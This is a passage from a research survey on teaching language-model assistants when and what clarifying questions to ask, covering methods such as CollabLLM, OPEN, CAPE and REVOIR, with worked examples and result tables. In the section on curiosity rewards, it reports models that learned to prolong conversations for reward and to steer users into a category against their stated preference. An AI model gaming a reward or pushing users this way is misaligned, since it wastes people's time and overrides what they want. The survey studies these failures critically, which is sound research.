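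Both fans would reply "the men's" to the second question, so the model still couldn't tell them apart. That question scores the same as answering directly, and the method breaks ties in favour of the direct answer. Asking about the sport scores higher, but only because the model knows who won the rugby. If it wrongly told the rugby fan "New Zealand", that question would also score 1/2 and the method would prefer the direct answer. The method therefore discourages questions whose answers the model can't use.

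The researchers trained three small models with DPO on preferences of this kind and tested them on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search queries. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers that it found. Apart from the first row, the models in this table always ask one question before answering:

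| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, no questions | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Example questions only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Questions ranked by an ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Questions ranked by the probability of the right answers | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Questions ranked by whether the final answers were right | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The ordinary reward model, which scores a question without access to what follows, added little for two of the three models. Ranking by probability, which is close to STaR-GATE's method, did better for those two. Checking the final answers did best for all three, though only narrowly for Llama 3.

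Asking first also raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 on questions with only one accepted answer. The paper concludes that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when nothing is ambiguous. The gain may also have come from hints, because GPT-4 played the user and, unlike most real users, could see the expected answer. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but a reply can give a strong hint without containing it.

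### Learning when not to ask

A model that always asks would soon annoy people, so the researchers also trained versions that could choose between asking and answering. The Llama 2 version answered 44% of the questions directly and scored 24.3, better than the 21.1 for never asking but well below the 32.8 for always asking.

The model was only slightly better at choosing when to ask than a random baseline that answered directly just as often, which scored 23.4. Its choices agreed with human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the baseline. The gap was wider, 61.9% to 55.4%, on a second measure that counts a direct answer as the correct decision only if the question is clear and the model's answer is right. The model seems to have learned more about when its own answers are reliable than about when people would find a question ambiguous.

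A separate classifier trained to decide whether to ask matched the human labels more often, at 59.0%, but led to slightly worse final answers. An ambiguous question isn't always worth clarifying if the model will get the answer wrong anyway.

### CollabLLM: rewarding any helpful turn

Double-turn preferences look one question ahead and need a short correct answer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer work such as writing an article. They score every reply, whether it is a question, a suggestion or a draft, by simulating several turns that might follow. The score for a reply m is

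MR(m) = 𝔼[ S − min(λ · N, 1) + J ]

where S measures success at the task, N is the number of tokens in the conversation, and J is a model judge's rating from 0 to 1 for qualities such as interactivity. λ sets the penalty for length, which can't exceed 1. The average is over simulated continuations.

In an invented example, a user asks for a blog post and λ is 0.0001. Asking about the tone first leads to a success score of 0.6, a conversation of 2,000 tokens and a rating of 0.8, for a total of 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.2. Writing a draft at once leads to a success score of 0.5, a conversation of 3,000 tokens and a rating of 0.4, for a total of 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.6. Asking first therefore scores 0.6 higher, but two thirds of that difference comes from the judge's rating and only a sixth from a better post.

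The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and cost. These are the results for the original model, the same model with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions, and the version that the researchers trained with DPO during live simulated conversations:

| Measure | Original | Prompted | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
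| Documents: similarity to the target article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: interactivity rating | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the prompted model. The absolute differences in their table are about two to four points. Interactivity rose far more, as expected, since the reward includes a rating for it.

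After training on coding conversations, the model also asked for clarification more often on a different kind of task, answering questions about a passage of text. The rate rose from 16% to 53% for ambiguous questions and from 10% to 28% for clear ones, so the model had become more likely to ask in general as well as better at noticing ambiguity.

### CollabLLM with real people

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person first answered a few questions about their topic to get a rough idea of what they wanted. After that, they wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing over at least eight turns with one of the three assistants, without knowing which.

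Users were 17.6% more satisfied with CollabLLM than with the original model, and they spent 10.4% less time. About 57% of CollabLLM's users gave their document a top rating of 9 to 10, compared with 39% of the original model's users. People took the longest with the prompted assistant, and one complained that it kept asking the same questions. CollabLLM's users liked that it made them think of things they hadn't considered, but one complained of having to repeat information.

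This is useful evidence because a model that learned from a simulated user did better with real ones. The result doesn't isolate the value of the questions, since the model was also rewarded for suggestions, brevity and an engaging manner. Participants rated their own documents, and nobody independent compared the finished work. They also had to stay for eight turns, which may have favoured an assistant that was pleasant to talk to over one that could finish in two.

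### Removing a profile and recovering it

Simulating whole conversations for every possible question takes a lot of computing. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google method that avoids this by working backwards from a complete user profile. The idea comes from diffusion models, which learn to produce pictures by adding noise to real ones and training a network to remove it. In this method, the noise is missing information about the user.

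One of their profiles describes a film viewer who likes action, adventure, fantasy and comedy, enjoys the work of Steven Spielberg, Michael Bay and Ron Howard, and has little interest in animated musical dramas. Gemini 2.0 sorts these facts from general to specific and writes a question for each one that would reveal it. A program then removes the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific. The lack of interest in animated musicals goes first, then the directors, and finally the genres, leaving the profile empty.

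Each removal makes one training example. The input is the remaining profile, and the target is the question that would recover the fact just removed. The model learns to ask which genres the user likes when the profile is empty, and to ask about directors when only the directors and the musicals are missing. In use, it asks general questions before specific ones, as people often do in conversation.

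The researchers trained Gemma 7B on these examples, using profiles that a language model had written from people's film ratings. In the test, the model could ask a simulated user who had the full profile up to ten questions. The researchers then compared the recovered profile with the original using ROUGE and BLEU, which measure word overlap from 0 to 1. Training raised ROUGE from 0.40 to 0.68 and BLEU from 0.28 to 0.49.

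The method gives each question a clear target and needs no judge during training, but it treats every fact in the profile as worth recovering. Someone who wants a film for tonight may need to mention only that they are watching with a six-year-old, which no profile of their general taste would include. The experiment also didn't test whether the recovered profiles led to better recommendations. Since the training questions and the test came from the same kind of profile, the model could improve by learning which headings such profiles usually have.

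### Rewarding a model for predicting its user better

Other researchers keep the live conversation but reward each turn for what it reveals about the user. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to teach simulated students who preferred either hands-on activities or listening to an explanation. After every turn, a second model reads the conversation and estimates the probability of each preference. The researchers know the student's true preference, so they can reward the assistant when the estimated probability of that preference rises.

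Rewarding the rise works better than rewarding the current level. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.50 and the assistant learns nothing after the second turn:

| Turn | Probability of the true type | Reward for the rise | Reward for being above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Total | | 0.40 | 1.50 |

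With the reward in the last column, every extra turn adds another 0.40, even if it is small talk. Models trained on this reward learned to prolong the conversation. When the reward is the rise in the estimate, the total depends only on where the estimate starts and ends, so prolonging the conversation does not by itself increase the total.

Wan and colleagues added these rewards to an ordinary one for good teaching, and used Gemini 1.5 Pro to compare the resulting models with one trained on the ordinary reward alone. The model rewarded for the rise in probability won 75% of comparisons for personalisation but only 40% for conversation quality. The model rewarded for the rise in the logarithm of the probability won 74% for personalisation and 57.5% for conversation quality, so teaching could become more personal without making the conversation worse.

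A third kind of reward increased when the second model became more certain of the student's type, even if it was wrong. The assistant then tended to steer every student towards hands-on activities, even one who had expressed a preference for stories. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". An assistant can easily increase certainty by pushing the user into a category, so the reward has to depend on the user's true type. In real use nobody knows that type, which limits this kind of training to simulated users or people who have already described themselves. The two learning styles also represent a very small range of possible users.

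*RPS* (2026) rewards the model in each round according to how much closer its estimate of the user's hidden information gets to the truth, and scales the reward so that small gains late in a conversation still count. *InfoPO* (2026) compares the probability of the model's next action with and without the user's latest reply, and gives more credit when the reply makes a larger difference. This comparison doesn't require knowing the hidden information. If a user's budget changes which hotel an assistant books, the question about the budget earns credit. But a reply can also change the next action for the worse, so InfoPO combines this reward with one for the final result.

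### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

The most recent methods start with a complete request, delete parts of it, and reward the model for recovering them. The deleted parts serve as an exact list of what the user left out. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request for a picture. Qwen3-8B questioned a simulated user who had the full description, then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of the missing details that this description included.

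With one question allowed per missing detail, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the details and the untrained model 27.7%. When neither could ask questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the untrained model 14.8%. The training had therefore taught the model to ask questions rather than to guess better, which is a cleaner result than STaR-GATE's. The trained model's questions were also longer, by at least 20 words on average.

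The trained model was less good at deciding when to stop asking questions. When it could choose how many to ask, it usually asked fewer than there were missing details and recovered less information. Training with simulated users who might lose patience didn't help, even when the test users were equally impatient.

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same principle to 4,930 real requests to a commercial assistant. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" became "Help me work on this article." Even current models rarely asked questions about requests this vague. GPT-5.4 did so in 10.8% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 3.6%.

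The DialogGRPO method maps out many possible conversations before training starts. At each point in a conversation, a strong model that can see the missing details proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers them. A question's score is the sum of what it recovers immediately and the average quality of the final answers it could lead to, so a question can earn credit for leading to better ones later. Training then favours the questions that score higher than the others at the same point. When the score left out the quality of final answers, the model recovered almost as many details per question, but its final answers covered fewer of them.

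The results for Qwen3.5-27B show the difference between learning to ask and learning when to ask:

| Version | Asks when the request is very vague | Asks when the request is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With a prompt encouraging questions | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained on the best conversations only | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| DialogGRPO | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt made the model ask almost as often when it didn't need to as when it did. Both kinds of training largely fixed this, at least for requests of this type. On the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, which are quite different, DialogGRPO raised the rate of asking only from 1.1% to 16.3%.

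The score for how well the final answer covered the user's needs rose from 0.38 to 0.67 for very vague requests. But it also rose from 0.58 to 0.74 for complete requests, where the trained model hardly ever asked anything, so part of the improvement must come from writing answers that match the scoring list more closely.

### When the user, the oracle and the judge are all models

All these methods can reward questions that suit the simulator rather than real users. In STaR-GATE, GPT-4 invented the personas, wrote the ideal responses and judged the results. If GPT-4 is biased toward responses that mention a user's hobbies, its ideal responses will mention them and the Questioner will learn to ask about them. GPT-4 will then prefer the resulting responses, even though a real user might find the questions tiresome.

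STaR-GATE's win rate depends on which model simulates the user. After two rounds, it was 72% with Mixtral and 65% with Mistral 7B. With Gemma 7B, it peaked at 62%. Some of what the model learned carried over to other simulators, but it did best with the one used in training. In a separate experiment, Llama 3 8B played all three roles and still reached 65% after one round. Using one model for every role takes less compute, but that model's assumptions then affect the whole process.

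Simulated users also tend to be more cooperative and predictable than real ones. DialogGRPO's simulated user gives a missing detail whenever the model asks about it. Real people may give half an answer, change the subject or not know what they want until they see options. The researchers acknowledge this and say their gains are probably an upper limit.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They trained copies of the same small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was an ordinary language model instructed to play a user, which is the usual approach. The other was trained on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT.

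In conversations with the role-playing simulator, training raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people chose between two assistants' replies during writing tasks, they preferred this assistant to the untrained version only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulator 58% of the time. Making the simulator larger produced a significantly better assistant only when the simulator was built from human messages, not when it was a role-playing model.

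The result from Suh and colleagues seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which also trained with a role-playing simulator and did better with people. The two studies used different assistants, rewards and ways of collecting people's opinions, so either result could depend on those choices. Suh and colleagues rewarded the general quality of the conversation, not questions in particular. Still, their experiment is a strong reason not to treat a score from the training simulator as evidence that people will benefit.

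Pranav M R and colleagues ran the most direct test of questions with real people. In a preregistered study, 76 participants each tried to reproduce six photographs by describing them to an assistant and answering up to 15 of its questions, stopping whenever they liked. They used the trained model for half of the photographs and the untrained model for the rest. The trained model produced significantly closer matches, with fewer questions and in less time.

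People can evidently benefit from questions a model learned to ask in simulation. But the participants had the target photograph in front of them, so they always knew the right answer. Someone who asks for "a cosy picture for the living room" may be unable to answer a question about lighting until they have seen a few versions.

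## OPEN and REVOIR: calculating which question to ask and whether to ask it

STaR-GATE trains a model on questions that turned out well. An assistant can also estimate a question's value before asking it, as in OPEN and REVOIR. To do this, it needs hypotheses about the user, a probability for each, and a way to work out how an answer would change those probabilities. OPEN selects the question that would reveal the most about the user, while REVOIR selects the one that would most improve the result, and acts immediately if no question is worth the user's time.

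### Updating a belief about the user

A belief is a set of hypotheses with probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a cook is making dinner for a guest and thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the guest is vegetarian. The cook then hears that the guest had falafel for lunch. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis h after evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Suppose 60% of vegetarians and 20% of other people would have chosen the falafel. The chance that the guest is vegetarian and chose falafel is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The chance that the guest is not vegetarian and chose falafel is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The new probability that the guest is vegetarian is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or about 0.56.

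The cook is now less certain than before, because the chance that the guest eats meat has dropped from 70% to about 50%. Evidence can therefore make a question either more or less useful. The result also depends on the 60% and the 20%, and systems get such numbers in different ways.

### Expected information gain

Entropy can measure the uncertainty in a belief as well as disagreement between people, with 1 bit again meaning an even split between two possibilities. The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy H now, minus the average entropy after the answer y:

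EIG(q) = H(θ) − 𝔼[ H(θ | y) ]

Here θ stands for whatever the assistant is trying to learn about the user. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the measure in 1956 for choosing scientific experiments, and *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) describes it as still widely used.

Suppose the cook knows nothing about the guest's lunch, so the chance that the guest is vegetarian is still 0.3. The guest also wants to take the recipe home and is equally likely to prefer metric units or cups and ounces. If the guest answers truthfully, either question removes all uncertainty about its topic, so asking about units gains 1 bit of information and asking about diet gains 0.88 bits.

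An unpredictable answer isn't necessarily informative. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking people about their favourite ice cream to learn their taste in films. The answer is hard to predict, but it doesn't help because the two tastes are unrelated. Methods that score a question only by how unpredictable its answer is can give useless questions like this a high score.

### Value of information

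The cook would probably rather know about the diet, even though the units question gains more information. Value of information explains why. It compares the best result the assistant can expect now with the best it can expect after an answer. If b is the current belief and U(θ, a) is how good action a would be for a user of type θ, the value of acting now is

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

and the value of information of a question is

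VoI(q) = 𝔼[ V(belief after the answer) ] − V(b)

Suppose that serving the right kind of dish is worth 1 and using the right units is worth 0.05. If the cook doesn't ask, the best guess is a meat dish, which is right 70% of the time. Each question subtracts 0.05 because it uses up some of the guest's patience.

| | Diet question | Units question |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 0.88 bits | 1 bit |
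| Expected value without asking | 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 |
| Expected value after asking | 1 | 0.05 |
| Value of information | 0.30 | 0.025 |
| Value after the cost of asking | 0.25 | −0.025 |

The cook should ask about the diet and guess the units. Choosing by information gain would put the units question first. Asking until the cook was certain would mean asking both questions, for a net gain of 0.225, which is less than the 0.25 from asking only about the diet.

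An answer has value only if it could change what the assistant does. If the cook had only vegetables in the kitchen, asking about diet would still gain 0.88 bits of information but would be worth nothing. Apart from the burden of asking, the value of information can't be negative for an assistant that updates its belief correctly, because it can always do what it would have done without the answer.

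Many systems instead ask until their confidence passes a fixed threshold, regardless of how serious a mistake would be. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compared the two approaches on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Guessing an animal correctly was worth 1 and a correct diagnosis was worth 10, so the same level of doubt could justify a question about a diagnosis but not about an animal. The value-of-information method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking. Dong and colleagues describe their method as free of parameters, but someone still has to decide how much a correct diagnosis is worth and how large the penalty for asking should be.

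People seem to weigh roughly similar things. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people scenes such as a customer asking a bartender, "What drinks do you have?" People were more likely to ask what the customer wanted when the customer's taste was uncertain and there were many drinks, and they tended to list all the drinks when there were few.

In a second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they were to ask for clarification in various scenes, from 0 to 100. In one scene, a friend asked for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Going from one possibility to two raised the rating by about 20 points, but a third possibility made no clear difference. When a wrong guess would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, the rating rose by only about 4 points. A strict calculation would also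 have given a higher rating for three possibilities than for two, since a guess is then wrong more often.

### How OPEN chooses a question

OPEN, short for optimal preference elicitation with natural language, divides the work between GPT-4 and a small statistical model. Handa and colleagues used it to learn which news articles people wanted to read. It works in six steps:

1. GPT-4 names ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
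2. OPEN sets a prior, its belief before the user has said anything. Each feature has a weight, which is positive if the reader likes it and negative if not. The possible weights centre on zero and spread more widely for features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. The statistical model considers pairs of imaginary articles with two features each, and finds the pair with the highest expected information gain.
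4. GPT-4 puts this comparison into words and writes an example article for each option.
5. The user chooses an option. OPEN updates its belief about the weights with Bayes' rule and returns to step 3.
6. To predict a choice between two real articles, GPT-4 identifies the features of each, and the statistical model compares their scores.

The prior assumes only that readers are more likely to have strong feelings about science, whether positive or negative, than about something lower on the list. Ten features form 45 pairs, and comparing each pair with every other gives 990 comparisons, few enough for a computer to check them all.

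OPEN updates the belief using the probability that each type of user would choose each option. It calculates this probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, scoring each article by adding up the weights of its features. Suppose there are only two possible readers, equally likely, and the options are an article about science and food and an article about sport and politics. For the first reader, the science and food article scores 1.5 and the sport and politics article scores −0.5. For the second reader, the scores are swapped. The two scores differ by 2 for each reader, so the first would choose science and food with a probability of 0.88 and the second with a probability of 0.12.

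If the user chooses science and food, the probability that they are the first reader rises from 0.5 to 0.88. Entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.53, so the answer provides 0.47 bits of information about which reader the user is. It would provide none if both readers gave the same weights to the features being compared.

Real weights can take any value, and the exact calculation is too hard. OPEN therefore keeps a large sample of possible users, each with ten weights. After every answer, it gives more importance to the possible users who fit that answer, then draws a new sample based on them.

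### OPEN's study with people

Handa and colleagues recruited about 40 people for each combination of question type and prediction method. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose one New York Times article from each of 15 pairs. The articles ranged from weekly recipes to the fighting in Myanmar. The main score was the improvement in prediction accuracy, added up over time as in the GATE study.

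OPEN scored highest when it both chose the questions and made the predictions. When OPEN made the predictions in both cases, its questions led to better scores than GPT-4's comparison questions, which is evidence that calculating which question to ask helped. OPEN also predicted better than GPT-4 from the same answers, so part of its advantage came from keeping track of the user's weights.

GPT-4 made far better predictions from answers to its own open-ended questions than from answers to either kind of comparison question. Open-ended questions had also done best on articles in GATE's experiment. But OPEN's statistical model can't use free-form answers, so the researchers couldn't combine the best questions with the best predictor. One participant who answered the open-ended questions also complained that the chatbot "did not seem to pick up on many parts of my input."

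Expressing OPEN's chosen comparisons in ordinary language also mattered. Another group, who saw them as lists of ones and zeros with a key to the features, were much worse at conveying their preferences, and one participant described being thoroughly confused. All groups rated the mental effort about the same.

The researchers also asked people to rank the ten features by importance, but these rankings predicted their choices poorly. People may not know how much each feature matters to them, but part of the problem is that a ranking doesn't show how much more one feature matters than another. OPEN's predictions also got worse when the researchers reduced its weights to a ranking.

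Information gain suited this task because OPEN had to choose questions without information about which articles would come up later. It had no particular decision to improve, so it made sense to learn about the reader's preferences in general. But OPEN has no penalty for asking and no rule for stopping, and in the study a time limit ended each conversation. It also can't learn about preferences outside its ten features. If GPT-4 leaves article length out of those features, OPEN's comparisons can't reveal that a reader wants short articles.

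### Learning from earlier people's answers

One way to avoid a fixed list of features is to describe a person by their answers to questions they haven't been asked yet. If a model could predict all those answers, there would be nothing left to find out except variation that no question can remove, such as day-to-day changes of mind. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on many earlier people's questions and answers. For a new person, the model simulates possible answers to each candidate question and calculates how much each answer would reduce the uncertainty in its predictions for the remaining questions. It then asks the question with the largest expected reduction, known as the expected information gain.

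The researchers tested this on OpinionQA, using survey respondents who weren't in the training data. For each person, the model could choose from 20 questions to ask and had to predict the answers to five others. After four questions it was right 59.9% of the time. An untrained model given random questions scored 40.9%. A model trained to predict from example answers, using the questions most similar to the five targets, scored 50.2%.

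Those gaps reflect both better training and better questions. Giving the model 25 questions to choose from instead of 10 raised its accuracy only from 59.3% to 60.7%, which suggests that the choice of question mattered less on average than the training.

The choice of question mattered more for unusual people. For answers that fewer than 30% of people gave, Wang and colleagues found that calculated questions improved accuracy over random ones by about five times as much as they did for all answers. In tests with mathematics students and with the game 20 Questions, the improvement was more than ten times as large for the uncommon answers. This makes sense, since a model can often guess a common opinion without asking anything.

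When an untrained model chose its questions by information gain in 20 Questions, its accuracy on the rare answers was almost 15% lower than with random questions, evidently because its estimates of what each answer would reveal were poor.

### New users and the average user

A new user with no history is a cold start. To handle this, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) built CAPE, described in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, which first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. People who want detailed explanations, for example, often want worked examples too, so an answer about one gives evidence about the other. After each answer, CAPE updates its estimate of the new user's preferences, including those it hasn't asked about.

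Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on problems and personas from PrefDisco. Each problem had up to 15 attributes to ask about, but a typical simulated user cared about only two to four. After five questions, GPT-4.1 wrote a response to fit the user's predicted profile. On the scale below, 0 is the score of a response written with no information about the user, and 100 is the score of one written with the full profile. The comparison model learned to ask questions through reinforcement learning. It has 8 billion parameters, while CAPE has 12,000.

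| Subject | Average profile, no questions | Reinforcement learning | CAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| Mathematics | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| Social reasoning | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 |
| Common sense | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |
| Mean | 75.5 | 68.5 | 80.8 |

The first column shows the results of assuming that everyone has the average preferences for that kind of problem. This approach asks no questions, yet it beat reinforcement learning in three of the four subjects. CAPE's five questions added only about five points to it.

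The paper also reports that CAPE needs between 2.5 and more than 15 times fewer questions than reinforcement learning to reach the same score. The largest differences are in social reasoning and common sense, where the reinforcement learning model scored lower after 15 questions than CAPE did after one. But CAPE starts from the average profile, which was already well ahead in those subjects, so most of that difference comes from information about people in general that CAPE had before it asked any questions.

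CAPE adapted its questions to the user's answers. In one example, CAPE and the other model both first asked whether the user wanted a conversational tone. CAPE followed a "no" with a question about formal definitions and a "yes" with one about humour, while the other model asked about academic citations after either answer. When two users gave different answers, CAPE's next question differed 39% to 62% of the time, compared with 0% to 28% for the other model.

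Choosing questions this way improved the final score modestly. Five questions chosen by calculation closed 24% of the gap between the average profile's score and the full profile's, and five chosen at random closed 21%. Calculating the choice therefore saves the user about one question. When the researchers removed the links between preferences, the score barely rose above the average profile's, no matter how many questions CAPE asked.

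### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues introduced REVOIR (rational enquiry via value-of-information reasoning) in September 2026. It needs no training and is designed for requests that don't come with a clear list of features. They treat the conversation as an assistance game, in which the user and the assistant share a goal but only the user knows what it is. The shared reward is the quality of the final result minus penalties for things such as reading a question, writing an answer or receiving the wrong result.

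One of their test questions was "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" There is a film from 1947 with Edmund Gwenn, a remake from 1994 with Richard Attenborough and a television version from 1973 with Sebastian Cabot. With invented numbers, REVOIR would handle it like this:

1. A language model writes several hypotheses about what the user means and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Say the three versions score 10, 8 and 2. Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.
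2. The model drafts an answer and grades it against each hypothesis. "Edmund Gwenn" scores 1 for the 1947 film and 0 for the others, so its expected score is 0.5.
3. The model proposes questions, such as "Which version do you mean?" For each question and each hypothesis, it simulates the user's reply, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and grades that. Here every reply leads to a correct answer, so the expected score is 1. If the exchange costs the user 0.1, asking is worth 0.9.
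4. REVOIR asks the best question if asking is worth more than acting. Since 0.9 is more than 0.5, it asks.

The first step replaces Bayes' rule with a language model's judgement of how well a hypothesis fits. The researchers considered using the probabilities that a model assigns to the user's words, but typos and the length of the text can affect these.

REVOIR can also maximise information gain. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability REVOIR gives the true hypothesis, and there are no penalties for asking or acting, the difference in expected reward between asking first and acting immediately is exactly the expected information gain. The researchers used a similar version, with penalties, as a comparison.

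### Letting the user correct a mistake

STaR-GATE and similar methods assume that the conversation ends when the assistant gives its answer. In practice, a user who gets the wrong Santa can say, "No, the remake." REVOIR includes this possibility by adding the value of a later correction to the value of acting now:

value of acting = expected score now + chance of a correction × (expected score afterwards − cost of the correction)

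REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of the most likely hypothesis, which is 0.5 in the example. If a correction, like a question, lowers the value by 0.1, answering "Edmund Gwenn" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.95. That is more than the 0.9 from asking, so REVOIR should now answer. Half the time the user gets what they wanted at once, and otherwise they write a short correction instead of a short reply to a question.

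This works only if the mistake does little harm. An assistant that deletes the wrong files or emails the wrong person can't rely on being corrected afterwards, so the calculation would favour asking.

The researchers tested both situations on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous queries. GPT-4o-mini played the user and also scored the final answers from 0 to 1. Messages cost nothing up to a word limit and more beyond it. These are results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the information-gain version given the same word limits as REVOIR:

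| Method | Questions, when the answer was final | Score | Questions and corrections, when users could correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Prompted to reason, then ask or answer | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| Information gain | 1.96 | 0.526 | 3.63 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |

When users could correct mistakes, REVOIR asked an average of 1.00 questions, down from 1.94, and received an average of 1.25 corrections. The other two interactive methods asked more questions than they had without corrections. All three reached similar scores, so REVOIR's main benefit here was taking up less of the user's time.

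With looser word limits, the information-gain version asked roughly nine questions per conversation without improving much. It kept reducing its uncertainty even after that stopped improving the answers.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

A model that reasons more before replying does not necessarily ask more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, with a prompt that let it ask or answer but without REVOIR's calculation. Above the low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only a little and unevenly. Other reasoning models followed a similar pattern. The researchers suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to write a better answer rather than to consider whether a question would help.

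Claude Haiku 4.5 asked few questions under any method, and almost none when it could expect corrections. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered a question about Santa by listing the actors from four versions instead of asking which one the user meant. With more reasoning, direct answers like this scored higher than every method that asked questions, including REVOIR.

The scoring partly explains this, since GPT-4o-mini didn't take marks off for length or for answering other readings of the query. But a short list is often a good response, as with the man and the tie in the PIE benchmark. A fuller calculation would treat a list as a third option beside asking and guessing, with a penalty for the time it takes to read. Lists work less well when each answer is long, and not at all when the assistant has to do one thing, such as cook a particular breakfast.

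### Breakfast in a simulated kitchen

ADAPT, REVOIR's second test, involves exactly that. An assistant prepares breakfast in a text-based kitchen with over 230 objects, for a simulated user with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences that the result satisfies. All the methods below used Llama 3.1 70B, and the new personas are ones that the trained methods had not encountered in training:

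| Method | Familiar personas | New personas | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| STaR-GATE | 34.1% | 33.5% | 2 |
| Reflection-DPO, trained for ADAPT | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR, with example profiles | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Given all the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

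REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for Reflection-DPO, a policy that other researchers had fine-tuned for this benchmark. It also asked about a fifth as many questions. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other methods could ask along the way.

The example profiles helped by showing REVOIR what breakfast preferences usually look like. For the familiar personas, the examples included the profile of the user it was serving, so 56.0% is the fairer figure. Without any examples, REVOIR still did about as well as always asking, while asking a tenth as many questions.

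REVOIR's performance depended heavily on how it represented its belief about the user. The version in the table listed 16 possible preferences, such as butter over oil, and kept a separate probability for each. Another version used six complete profiles instead. Without examples, it satisfied between 33% and 36% of preferences, no better than an ordinary prompt. Six profiles are unlikely to include one that matches the user, and an answer about butter can't correct one part of a profile without affecting the rest. Both versions used the same rule for asking questions, so that rule alone can't explain REVOIR's success.

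### Limits of the calculation

REVOIR looks only one question ahead. It calculates how much one more answer would improve its action, so it can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose a local restaurant is worth 0.6 to a user, and one out of town is worth 1 if the user has a car and is free before six, and 0 otherwise. Each condition holds independently with probability 0.5, so the distant restaurant is worth 0.25 on average. Learning that the user has a car would raise that to 0.5, which is still less than 0.6, and the same is true of learning that the user is free before six. Neither question alone would change the choice, so REVOIR would book the local restaurant without asking. Asking about the car, and then about the time if the answer is yes, would raise the average result by 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. With a penalty of 0.02 per question, the average penalty would be 0.03.

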